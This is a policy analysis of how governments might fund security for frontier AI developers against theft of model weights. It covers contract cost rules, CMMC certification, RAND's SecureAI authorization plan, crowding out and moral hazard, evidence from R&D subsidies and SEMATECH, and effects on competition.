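Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays what the contractor spends on the work, usually with a fee on top. It repays only "allowable" costs, as defined in *Subpart 31.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. To be allowable, a cost must be reasonable, follow accounting standards, fit the terms of the contract and belong at least partly to the work the government is buying. Security spending usually qualifies, and the regulation specifically allows guards' wages and equipment, depreciation on protective equipment and buildings, and the expense of meeting military requirements.

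The government's share of a contractor's security costs depends on who benefits from the spending. A contractor can charge the full cost of something to a government contract only if it buys it solely for that contract. If the spending also helps other customers, the contractor treats it as an indirect cost and divides it among the parts of its business in proportion to the benefit each receives. For a hypothetical developer with 1 percent of its business in government work, the government might cover about 1 percent of such a cost.

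| What the developer buys | Cost | What the government repays |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated servers for the Pentagon's copy of a model | $50 million | $50 million |
| Staff vetting and network monitoring for the whole company | $500 million a year | $5 million a year |
| A secure building for the whole company, written off over 20 years | $1 billion | $500,000 a year |

For company-wide security, a cost-reimbursement contract therefore works like a matching grant whose rate is the government's share of the developer's business. In the earlier example, the right rate was 80 percent, which added $2.76 billion to security spending. A 1 percent rate would add about $11 million.

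The reasonableness test is another obstacle. A cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would pay it, and the contractor has to prove this if an official objects. An auditor could fairly doubt that the cost of SL5 is reasonable, since no competitor has paid it. An agency could largely remove that doubt by requiring SL5 in the contract.

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum and the developer keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The developer has to recover its security costs through the price. If the contract requires the same protection from every bidder, they can all charge more and taxpayers pay the difference. But a developer that goes beyond the requirement has to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower profit. Any developer also saves money by doing the minimum, so the agency has to inspect the work.

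### Clearances for companies

The National Industrial Security Program sets the rules for contractors that handle classified information. The government pays for background investigations of the contractor's staff, while the company pays for its security officers, secure rooms, safes and alarms and recovers what it can through its contracts. The federal government estimated industry's 2011 costs at about $1.26 billion, or very roughly $100,000 for each of the more than 10,000 cleared sites.

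A company can get a clearance only if an agency or an already cleared company sponsors it for a particular job that requires classified information. A contract can therefore be worth more to a developer's security team than the money it brings, since cleared employees can read intelligence about the hackers they face.

Some companies stay out of the program. Mitch and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't depend on government work can give up classified contracts if the rules become too burdensome. Frontier developers can do this because most of their customers are private.

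### Cyber rules for defense contractors

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information have to follow DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause that requires 110 security measures. They also have to pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the information. The Pentagon gave companies until the end of 2017 to comply and mostly trusted them to report their own compliance. In 2019, auditors found that some contractors in a sample lacked multifactor login, managed software flaws poorly or failed to protect the information properly.

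The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds checks that contractors are meeting their existing duties. The Pentagon described the system and estimated its costs in a 2024 regulation.

| CMMC level | Security requirements | Who checks | Estimated cost for a larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic measures | The company, every year | About $4,000 a year |
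| 2 | The 110 measures | The company or an outside assessor, every three years | About $118,000 for each outside assessment cycle |
| 3 | 24 further measures | Government assessors, every three years | About $21 million at the start and $4 million a year for the further measures |

The cost estimates for the first two levels cover only the assessments, because contractors were already required to have the security measures in place. The Pentagon expected contractors to pass some of the expense on to it through higher contract prices, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The department left the rules on allowable costs unchanged and created no fund for compliance. It considers protecting sensitive government information a normal business expense that companies should plan for.

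CMMC requirements began appearing in defense contracts when a further rule took effect on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register (2025)). The Pentagon expected the rule to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. Government assessors had examined only 357 companies by late 2024, so the plan relied on private assessors, who would complete 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth.

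On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which would have made outside assessments a common condition of contracts from that November. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Officials cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). They feared that many businesses would leave the defense industry, and one estimate put the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

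During the suspension, the Department of War is relying on companies' self-assessments and a few government assessments. A task force had outlined short- and medium-term fixes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The shortage of assessors should matter much less for frontier AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a small government team could inspect them all. The fear of losing suppliers is more relevant. The Pentagon gave up outside checks on most contractors because it wanted to keep buying from them, even though the checks covered ordinary security measures that the companies had promised years earlier. It would find it even harder to insist on SL5 from a developer whose model it badly wanted.

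### What the government buys from AI developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, for AI that could help with national security work. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it signed. Because OpenAI's agreement paid a fixed amount for prototypes, it didn't reimburse a share of the company's security costs, and OpenAI had to pay for any extra protection out of the agreed payments or its own money.

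Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government their chatbots for $1 for a year. These promotional prices were meant to win long-term customers, but they were too low to fund security, so private customers and investors were in effect paying to secure the service the government used.

The Pentagon later used these companies' models for more sensitive work. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon run OpenAI models on classified networks. Anthropic lost its place as a supplier the next month in the dispute over its terms of use. A secure site takes years to build and pay for, so a developer would take a serious risk by relying on income that one official could cut off within months. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much money from any of these agreements went to security.

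The Energy Department's national laboratories offer a different arrangement, in which the government runs a developer's model on its own machines. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. The government already pays for the laboratory's guards, fences and networks, so that copy is protected without OpenAI having to build anything. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to the government-owned sites in Nevo's plan, though it is far smaller and OpenAI keeps its main copies elsewhere.

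Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to develop scientific AI models with industry. AI companies want to train on the laboratories' decades of scientific data, and the laboratories can produce more with simulations. The money is for research, not for securing the companies.

These partnerships could make theft harder or easier. CSIS suggests they may deter some attackers, because the United States could mistake an attempt to steal a model for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly. But the same mistake could start a dangerous confrontation. The partnerships also connect more companies and universities to shared data. As the laboratories' systems become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target a partner with weaker security, and that partner may be the AI developer.

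### How far the money could go

The four agreements of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total. If the SL5 sprint costs $30 billion, the invented figure used earlier, they would cover less than 3 percent of it, even if the developers spent all the money on security and delivered no AI. Anthropic's agreement was capped at $200 million, about 0.25 percent of what it raised from investors in November 2026.

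A more realistic share for security might be a tenth, or $80 million. That would nearly cover the starting cost of CMMC Level 3 at four large companies, which the Pentagon's estimate puts at $84 million. So these contracts could plausibly pay for a solid set of additional controls around government work. But the government would have to buy $60 billion of AI a year to raise $30 billion over five years from a tenth of its purchases. That is more than the Senate's draft bill provides for active-duty Army pay.

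The Pentagon has awarded larger technology contracts. In 2022 it gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. An AI contract of that size could support a serious security program, but most of the money would still have to pay for computing.

Contracts are better suited to a small site for the government's own use. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to run a separate cloud for the intelligence agencies, in a deal worth up to $600 million. Amazon had a paying customer for the secure system, and the agencies got commercial technology without designing it themselves. An AI developer could run a finished model for intelligence agencies on similar terms. This would serve much the same purpose as the small pilot sites that Nevo and other supporters of public funding want, and agencies could pay for it from their ordinary computing budgets.

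### RAND's plan to authorize developers for federal use

Mitch and colleagues propose using the government's buying power more systematically. Under their plan, SecureAI, a developer would need authorization before federal agencies could use its models. The White House budget office would issue the policy and procurement officials would write it into contracts, without a new law from Congress. The General Services Administration would run SecureAI as an extension of FedRAMP, its program for approving cloud services.

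The required security would depend on what agencies use the model for.

| Authorization level | Typical government data | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement data, security data on transport and infrastructure | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data for intelligence analysis and military decisions | SL5 |

A developer would first learn which level applied. It would then hire an accredited firm to test its security and submit a plan showing how it met the requirements. If the FedRAMP office approved, the authorization might last two years. During that time, the developer would scan for weaknesses, report incidents and go through a new assessment after a major change to the model. If it failed to fix a problem, the office could bar it from new federal work or revoke the authorization.

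Agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues note that developers don't have to apply the same controls to the internal systems where they build the models. A spy who got into those systems could steal the weights or tamper with a model before it reached the approved cloud. RAND's SecureAI plan would extend the requirements to development, mainly because a corrupted model could give military officers or intelligence analysts false answers.

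The plan does not fund developers, who would pay to meet the requirements themselves and decide whether federal business was worth the expense. It covers only companies that want to sell to the government, and a developer could stop at SL3 by selling only for less sensitive uses. Mitch and colleagues recognize that this limits how strict the requirements can be, since a very expensive standard might lead the best developers not to sell to the government at all.

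Requiring the top level, SL5, creates a more immediate problem because the government already uses frontier models for classified work and no one can yet build SL5. Enforcing the requirement now would take those models away from soldiers and analysts, while waiving it until the technology is ready would give developers less reason to hurry. A waiver seems much more likely, given that the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos even after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. FedRAMP has had a similar problem on a smaller scale, with some agencies using uncertified cloud services when approvals took too long.

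Another weakness is that the levels depend on the sensitivity of the government's data, not the danger of the model. An extremely capable model that an agency used only for personnel records could qualify with SL3 or less, though a foreign intelligence service would want its weights just as much as if the model analyzed Top Secret reports. A dangerous model that the developer kept for its own research would need no authorization.

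### The copies outside the contract

The security requirements in government contracts mostly protect government information. CMMC, the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program, for instance, applies to a contractor's own systems only if they store, process or transmit information covered by a defense contract. A developer's commercial weights usually don't count as covered information, because the company made them with its own money for its own business. The developer can set up a separate network for defense work and leave its research systems unchanged.

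Suppose a spy has a 20 percent chance of stealing a model from the developer's commercial systems and a 5 percent chance of stealing it from a government site, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 24 percent. If a contract pays to cut the risk at the government site to 1 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 21 percent. Halving the commercial risk instead would lower the overall chance to 14.5 percent.

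The contract may still be a good purchase, because the government site also holds secret data and analysts' questions. But it does little to keep the weights from a foreign state. The rules on allowable costs make this problem worse, since a developer recovers the full cost of a separate government system but only a small fraction of the cost of protecting the whole company.

Some of the benefit may spread anyway. Engineers who learn to build an isolated network for the Pentagon can use the same methods elsewhere. A company may find it simpler to keep one system for vetting staff or logging in than two. The Pentagon also points out that companies can show a CMMC certificate to other customers as proof of good security. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might value that, which would give the developer a commercial reason to extend the controls.

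These effects are probably strongest for cheap measures that don't disturb anyone's work, such as better login systems, and weakest for the measures that matter most at SL5. A small group of cleared engineers can work on an isolated network, but a research division would lose much of its speed on one.

The evidence on whether defense contracts improve security across a company is thin and mostly discouraging. The 2019 audits found poor security even on contractors' systems that held defense information, so the same companies probably did not do much better on their other systems. Google won a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract in December 2022, while Linwei Ding was copying the company's AI chip secrets. In late 2023, Russian intelligence hackers got into Microsoft, which ran clouds for secret government work, through an old test account that had no multifactor login. They read senior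 executives' email and later reached some of the company's source code.

Two cases can't show how often this happens, and Google and Microsoft might have been less secure without their government work. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on companies' security to say which of the programs they studied worked best. But the Microsoft break-in resembles the kind of attack a frontier developer should worry about. Microsoft had money, expertise and years of experience with classified systems, but the hackers came in through a part of the business that no one was paying it to protect.

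## Would public money replace what developers would have spent anyway?

If a government paid to protect a developer's whole business, not just the part that serves the Pentagon, the developer might cut its own security budget. People who worry about this often treat two problems as one. Crowding out happens when public spending replaces private spending that would have happened anyway. Moral hazard happens when a company takes less care because someone else will bear part of the losses from a failure.

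If the government sends 50 guards to a data center and the developer lays off 50 of its own, public spending has crowded out private spending. The site is as safe as before, and taxpayers have in effect given the guards' wages to the developer's shareholders. If the government instead promises to compensate the developer after a theft, and the developer lays off the same 50 guards, the problem is moral hazard. This does more damage because nobody replaces the guards.

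### Buying the same protection twice

In the earlier invented example, a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, and spending z billion dollars on security cut the probability of theft to 0.5/(1 + z). The developer spent $1.24 billion, while the best amount for society was $4 billion.

If the state buys g billion dollars of the same protection, the probability of theft becomes 0.5/(1 + g + z). The developer's expected cost is then z + 5/(1 + g + z), which is smallest when g + z = 1.24. The developer therefore wants $1.24 billion of security in total, regardless of who pays for it.

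| The state buys | The developer spends | Total security | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.24 billion | $1.24 billion | 22% |
| $1 billion | $0.24 billion | $1.24 billion | 22% |
| $3 billion | Nothing | $3 billion | 12.5% |
| $4 billion | Nothing | $4 billion | 10% |

The first $1 billion of public money buys no extra security. A $3 billion program adds only $1.76 billion in security spending, so taxpayers pay about $1.70 for each extra dollar of protection. Economists call the share of public spending that wouldn't have happened otherwise its additionality. Here it is zero for the $1 billion program, 59 percent for $3 billion and 69 percent for $4 billion. A small subsidy for ordinary security can therefore be the worst value, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

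In the same example, moral hazard makes theft more likely. If the government promises to cover half of the developer's $10 billion loss, the developer will cut its security spending to $0.58 billion and the risk of theft will rise from 22 to 32 percent. If the government promises to cover 80 percent, the developer will spend nothing and the risk will rise to 50 percent.

Even without a written promise, a developer may expect the government to rescue it because the armed forces depend on its models. It may also expect customers to blame the government if spies get into a site that federal officials designed and guarded. Either belief lowers the loss the developer expects from a theft, and so lowers what it will spend to prevent one.

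### Supplying what a developer can't buy

In the $1 billion case, public money fully replaced the developer's own spending because the state bought something the developer would have bought anyway. If the state supplies something the developer would not have bought, the developer can end up spending more of its own money.

Suppose half of the attacks in the example use methods that only someone with secret intelligence can recognize. The developer's spending then works against only the other half, so the risk of theft is 0.25 + 0.25/(1 + z). Because no budget can push the risk below 25 percent, the developer spends just $0.58 billion and accepts a 41 percent risk. If an intelligence agency then explains how to recognize the hidden methods, the developer's spending works against every attack. The developer raises its spending to $1.24 billion, and the risk falls to 22 percent. The agency's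 help therefore adds about $0.66 billion of private spending, even if it costs taxpayers very little.

Some public help leaves developers safer even though they spend less. If government researchers published a tool that doubled the protection each dollar buys, the developer would cut its budget from $1.24 billion to $1.08 billion, but the risk of theft would fall from 22 to 16 percent. An official who looked only at the developer's budget would wrongly conclude that the tool had failed.

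Free guards and routine penetration tests mostly replace services a developer could buy itself, so they are likely to crowd out its own spending. Classified intelligence, checks against secret databases and test attacks that imitate a particular foreign service are less likely to do so. If the NSA attacks a developer's systems for eight months, the developer might cancel a commercial test it had planned, but it might also spend money fixing weaknesses the attack revealed.

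### What research subsidies did

There doesn't seem to be any public study of how government help changes what AI developers spend on security. For decades, economists have studied the similar question of whether research subsidies replace companies' own research spending, with mixed results.

One of the cleaner tests comes from northern Italy, where only firms whose proposals scored above a set threshold received research subsidies. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) compared the investment of firms on either side of that threshold. Firms that barely passed and firms that barely failed are probably much alike, so a difference in their later investment likely comes from the subsidy.

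Bronzini and Iachini found no significant increase in investment for the firms as a whole. But small firms raised their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, so they spent the public money on top of their own. Larger firms didn't raise theirs, so the subsidy seems to have paid for things they would have bought anyway. This is discouraging for proposals to subsidize large developers such as Google. However, the study mainly measures the effect on firms near the score threshold, and firms whose proposals scored much higher might have responded differently. Research on at least one other program also found that larger firms responded more, so firm size isn't a reliable guide everywhere.

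Evidence from defense research is more hopeful. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could be misleading. The paper therefore used predicted changes in defense research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects.

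Moretti and colleagues report that a 10 percent increase in government-financed research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research, so public money attracted private money instead of replacing it. Public funding also increased private research in the same industry in other countries, so an American program to develop secure hardware might help foreign companies too.

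How many private dollars this brings in depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. If the government spends $1 billion on an industry's research and companies spend $4 billion, another $100 million of public money would bring in $200 million to $240 million from companies. If the government spends $4 billion and companies spend $1 billion, another $400 million of public money would bring in only $50 million to $60 million. The percentages are hard to apply when public spending starts near zero, as it does for developers' security.

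Tax relief works more like a matching grant, because it lowers the price of each extra unit of research. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, used a change in the firm-size limits for a British tax relief to estimate that a 1 percent fall in the price of research raised the amount of research firms did by about 2.6 percent. A firm that had spent $100 million would then do $102.6 million of research. The firm would pay about $101.6 million and taxpayers about $1 million, so the firm's own spending would rise by more than the cost of the relief.

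The British firms responded strongly, probably because they were fairly small and short of finance, a problem that leading AI developers don't have. In the worked example, by contrast, a 1 percent fall in the price of security raises the developer's total spending by only about 0.9 percent, so its own share of the bill falls slightly.

### SEMATECH and shared research

SEMATECH is probably the best-known American case of rival companies and the government jointly funding research. Fourteen American chip makers formed the consortium in 1987, when Japanese competitors were taking their customers and the Pentagon worried about relying on foreign chips. The Pentagon's research agency contributed just under half of the budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million, and sent engineers to a shared site in Texas.

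In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two explanations of how members benefited from SEMATECH. If it committed them to research that helped the whole industry, which each would otherwise have left to the others, their total research spending should have risen. If it instead let them share results, so that 14 companies didn't each pay for the same experiment, their spending should have fallen.

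They compared members with nonmembers in a sample of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's age, its past research spending and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership appeared to reduce research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year, which was 9 percent of the industry's research. The drop could be three times as large as the federal subsidy because one shared experiment can replace the same experiment at several companies.

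If members learned as much as before, the lower spending was a saving. But Irwin and Klenow point out that companies already have a private reason to save money by sharing research, so such savings don't explain why taxpayers should contribute. They also asked all 14 current and former members what had happened to their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less.

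In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the same data and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. In one case, the published fall in members' research spending was about one percentage point of sales, but they found a fall of about a hundredth of a point. Only six of the 71 firms in the original data had ever been SEMATECH members, and 12 weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but their estimates still changed a lot with the choice of firms and method. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

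They also showed how sharing could increase research. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each need the same $300 million of preliminary research before they can start their own $100 million projects, and that each project would bring in $300 million. Alone, each company would lose $100 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $150 million on it and $100 million on its own project, and makes a profit of $50 million. Total research spending rises from zero to $500 million. Several AI developers could be in this position with SL5 if they all need the same new hardware before they can design secure sites around it.

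After the federal subsidy ended in 1996, members kept SEMATECH going and contributed more than they had before. Flamm and Wang take this as the most certain evidence that members found it valuable. It also suggests that companies might have paid for some of the earlier work themselves, although it doesn't show that they would have started the consortium without federal help. Given this uncertainty, public funding with an end date seems reasonable. Before spending more, officials could see whether developers valued the shared security research enough to take over its cost.

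### From research to security

This evidence is a fairly good guide to the research in Nevo's plan, since designing tamper-resistant hardware is research too, but a poorer guide to spending on guards, staff vetting and isolated buildings. A successful public research project can lead to a new product and give companies a reason to invest more. Hiring another guard mostly reduces losses, and makes the next guard less valuable. Public money for guarding a site is therefore more likely to replace private money than the defense research results suggest.

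The small Italian firms probably responded well because, like the British ones, they were short of finance. The larger Italian firms are more like frontier developers, though they were presumably still far smaller than Google.

Public money can replace only spending that a developer had planned. Developers would probably have paid for much of their move to SL3 without help, but none of them has promised to reach SL5 alone. Public money should therefore displace more private spending on ordinary measures at the lower levels than on the most expensive protection at the top. This favors Nevo's focus on SL5 over a general security subsidy, provided the money buys defenses that work.

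Displacement may be harder to detect in security than in research. An engineer who maintains a company's servers also helps to secure them, and the time researchers lose to security rules doesn't appear in any security budget. A developer could move such costs into or out of its "security" spending without changing what anyone does.

### Terrorism insurance as a model for sharing losses

A government that shares losses can limit moral hazard by leaving enough of each loss with the company. The United States tries to do this with terrorism insurance. *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026) explains that standard commercial policies covered terrorism before the September 2001 attacks. Insurers then became reluctant to cover a risk they couldn't predict, so Congress created a program to share the largest losses with them.

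Three terms decide how such a program divides a loss:

- The trigger is the total loss an attack must cause before the government pays anything.
- The deductible is what each insurer has to pay first.
- The federal share is the percentage of the remaining loss that the government covers.

Suppose the trigger is $500 million, the deductible is $1 billion and the federal share is 75 percent (these are not the program's real terms). If an attack costs an insurer $5 billion, the insurer pays the first $1 billion and a quarter of the remaining $4 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The government pays the other $3 billion. If the attack causes $400 million in losses, the government pays nothing.

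The insurer still has $2 billion at stake, so it has a reason to charge more for a badly protected building. Whether the owner becomes more careful depends on whether the insurer inspects the building and sets the price accordingly.

A similar backstop for AI developers could weaken or strengthen security, depending on whose losses it covered. If it covered the developer's own $10 billion loss in the worked example, the developer would spend less on security. If Congress instead made the developer liable for the $40 billion of harm to others, and the government covered $25 billion of that, the developer would face its own $10 billion loss plus the remaining $15 billion of liability. It would then raise its security spending from $1.24 billion to $2.54 billion, and the risk of theft would fall from 22 to 14 percent. Full liability for a state's attack might ruin developers, so a backstop could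 make such a law easier for them to accept.

Insurance is poorly suited to secret theft, though. The bombing of a building is obvious, but if nobody discovers a theft of model weights, there is no claim to divide.

The terrorism program also suggests that a backstop can be hard to end. In 2026, 25 years after the attacks, both chambers of Congress passed seven-year extensions, though the two versions still differed on key thresholds in late September (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

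### Paying for security that would not have happened

Several designs could reduce crowding out. In the worked example, each can bring total security spending to $4 billion, but the cost to taxpayers varies widely.

| Design | Cost to taxpayers | If officials don't know what the developer would have spent |
|---|---|---|
| The state buys all the security | $4 billion | Public money replaces whatever the developer had planned |
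| 80% matching grant | $3.2 billion | The grant still raises spending, but pays for some planned work |
| 80% matching grant above a baseline of $1.24 billion | $2.2 billion | The baseline may be too low or too high, so the design can fail |
| Payment for passing a perfect test | Just over $1.5 billion | The payment still rewards security, but may go to a developer that would have passed anyway |
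| A legal duty worth $2 billion, with the state buying the rest | $2 billion | The design works if inspectors can check the duty |

A matching grant limits crowding out because the developer has to spend its own money to get any public money. It also creates little moral hazard, since a theft would still cost the developer $10 billion. But about $1 billion of the $3.2 billion grant pays for security the developer had already planned. The developer may also claim ordinary computing costs as security, so someone has to audit its bills.

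A required baseline makes the developer spend a set amount of its own money before the grant pays anything. If officials set the baseline at $1.24 billion, which is what the developer would spend without a grant, the grant pays only for additional work. If they set it any lower, taxpayers again pay for work the developer had already planned. If they set it above about $2.1 billion, the developer does better by refusing the grant and spending only the $1.24 billion.

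Last year's spending is a poor baseline for a grant to a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer spent $200 million on security last year and would have spent $500 million this year without help. A grant covering 80 percent of the increase would give it $240 million and buy no extra security. A developer that expected such a program could also postpone security work to lower its baseline. Subsidizing only the increase over last year's spending therefore fails when nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the grant, which is the usual situation in AI security.

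A government that pays for tested results doesn't need to examine budgets. It would pay if its red team couldn't reach the weights, however much the developer had spent. In the example, just over $1.5 billion would be enough, because the developer also benefits from a safer model and would cover the rest of the cost itself.

Real tests are far from perfect, however. If a red team has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a poorly defended lab, half of such labs will pass one test and a quarter will pass two independent tests. Developers might also prepare for the red team's usual methods and neglect others. If the government pays for improvement between two tests, a developer could fail the first one on purpose. Paying developers to reach a fixed standard removes that incentive, but the money may go to a developer that would have met the standard anyway.

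Governments could avoid guessing what a developer had planned to spend by funding only security beyond a written legal standard. If the law required the equivalent of SL4, inspectors could check that the developer met it, and public money could pay for the further measures in SL5. The developer couldn't legally cut its own security below the required level when the public money arrived. Public money would still replace some private spending if the developer had planned to exceed the requirement, as Anthropic's research on extreme security suggests it might.

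This design depends on a law that requires developers to reach a set security level, and the main federal bill on frontier AI doesn't set one. Without such a law, the government could still refuse to fund any SL5 work until a developer had reached SL4 at its own expense. But a developer that didn't want the money could ignore both levels.

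## Who gets the help, and what it does to competition

A program that paid only for security beyond SL4 would have very few recipients. The models most worth stealing come mainly from the companies with the most computing power, so help aimed at the most dangerous models would go largely to the biggest developers. Smaller developers could fairly complain that the government was strengthening their competitors.

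How far this happens depends on the eligibility rule. RAND's top tier starts at a certain amount of training computation, and the main duties in the FRONTIER Act start at $1 billion of AI spending. Both thresholds pick out large companies. A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, such as helping someone break into a power grid. Mitch and colleagues describe a precedent in the chemical industry, where federal security standards applied to a facility only if it held more than set quantities of high-risk chemicals, regardless of the company's size.

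If eligibility depended on a model's abilities, a small developer that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would qualify. But companies that wanted the subsidy would also have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models were. A security mandate would give them a reason to make their models look harmless, so the two incentives would partly cancel out if the subsidy came with a mandate.

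### How help could become an advantage

Public money gives a developer more cash to compete with only if it replaces money the developer would have spent on security anyway. In the earlier invented example, an 80 percent matching grant cut the developer's own security spending from $1.24 billion to $0.8 billion, freeing $0.44 billion for chips, researchers or lower prices. If the grant covered only spending above $1.24 billion, the developer would pay about $1.79 billion of the $4 billion total and have no extra cash. Rules that limit this crowding out therefore protect competitors as well as taxpayers.

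This advantage would be small for the largest developers. The $0.44 billion is about half a percent of what Anthropic raised in November. The same sum would matter much more to a rival that had raised a few hundred million dollars in total.

A government seal of approval could be worth more than the grant. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that government agencies and businesses will be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. Suppose businesses spend $40 billion a year on AI and a seal moves 5 percent of that to the approved developers. Those developers would gain $2 billion a year in sales.

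If the seal reflects real security, customers are right to care about it, but the seal is unfair if an equally secure developer can't get one. The European Union avoids this problem with its seal for public computing centers. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a national center can receive the seal by matching the performance of any of the EU's established shared supercomputers, even if the EU paid nothing toward building the center. A security seal could work similarly, with the same inspection open to every developer that asks, whether or not it took public money.

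The greatest danger to competition probably comes from standards. Once a few subsidized developers have shown that SL5 is possible, lawmakers and large customers may start to require it. Unsubsidized developers might have to leave that part of the market. The subsidized companies would also have a good reason to lobby for the requirement.

### Why small firms might want a subsidy

A mandate without funding could hurt small developers even more. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict standards may favor wealthy companies and keep smaller ones out. They found that smaller health care providers had trouble completing the risk assessments required by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, because they lacked expertise and the rules were complex. Meeting SL4 would be far harder than completing a risk assessment, which is mostly paperwork.

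Suppose a security standard costs every developer $500 million a year, regardless of size. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for two hypothetical developers.

| | Developer with $20 billion in revenue | Developer with $1 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 2.5% | 50% |
| 80% grant for both | 0.5% | 10% |
| 80% grant for the larger one only | 0.5% | 50% |
| 80% grant for the smaller one only | 2.5% | 10% |

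A subsidy lowers the barrier only if small developers can get it. Congress created a similar subsidy in telecommunications, mainly to help smaller carriers. But taxpayers would pay $400 million a year to keep a company with $1 billion in revenue in the market, which would be justified only if the extra competition were worth that much.

An additional developer would also have to be worth the extra risk. In the earlier example of five developers with a 20 percent risk each, adding a sixth with the same security raises the chance of at least one theft from 67 to 74 percent. People who care mostly about theft may prefer fewer developers, while those who care mostly about prices, new ideas or concentrated power will want more.

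Some help for small firms is cheap. The US health department gives organizations covered by HIPAA templates, guidance and interactive tools for assessing their own risks. Flexible standards also save money. Chemical facilities had to meet 18 security objectives but could choose how, so a university with one building full of dangerous chemicals could control access to that building instead of fencing the campus. But a company without a security team may struggle to write a plan that satisfies inspectors. The payment card industry has a sensible compromise that AI regulators could copy. Its standard gives detailed instructions, but a company that can't follow one may use another method if it proves that the method meets the same objective.

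### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a grant for guarding the weights after release would be worth nothing to them. They would still benefit from tools that detect tampering during training, because a spy who secretly altered a model at that stage would affect everyone who later downloaded it.

An unfunded mandate would give open-weight developers an advantage, because only their competitors would have to pay to guard weights. It might push some of those competitors to publish their weights too. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year more by keeping its weights secret, but the law makes it spend $500 million a year to protect them. It would be better off releasing them, if the law allowed that. If a grant covered 80 percent of the spending, the developer would pay only $100 million a year and would keep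 the weights secret. This is a fairly good argument for attaching money to a strict mandate, although open-weight developers would then face competitors with public funding.

Whether that tilt is a problem depends on one's view of open release. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution paper by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), argues for a presumption against publishing frontier weights before an independent evaluation. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back if someone discovers a danger later. CNAS worries about leaving the open-weight market to Chinese companies and wants the government to support secure American open-weight models.

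A new EU law allows European projects to use the EU's share of large AI data centers for free if they develop open frontier models and are selected through an open competition. The United States could also give open-weight developers computing power, to make up for security grants they can't use. But it would make little sense to pay for SL5 security around a secret model while also paying for an open model with the same abilities, since a foreign intelligence service could download the open one.

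### Limits on companies that accept support

Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, think frontier AI may be a "natural oligopoly" because only a handful of companies can meet its demands for computing power, infrastructure, energy and safety work. If they are right, subsidizing the leaders would add little to a concentration that would exist anyway. CNAS is less sure how the market will develop, partly because cheap models that are good enough for most purposes could win a large share. In that case, subsidizing today's leaders could help them keep a position they would otherwise lose.

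The Hoover paper accepts close cooperation between the state and a few companies, as long as a company with special government support can't use it to gain an unfair competitive advantage. According to the paper, American governments used to protect competition in such cases by limiting vertical integration (owning several stages of a business, such as chips, data centers and models) or horizontal integration (combining with competitors).

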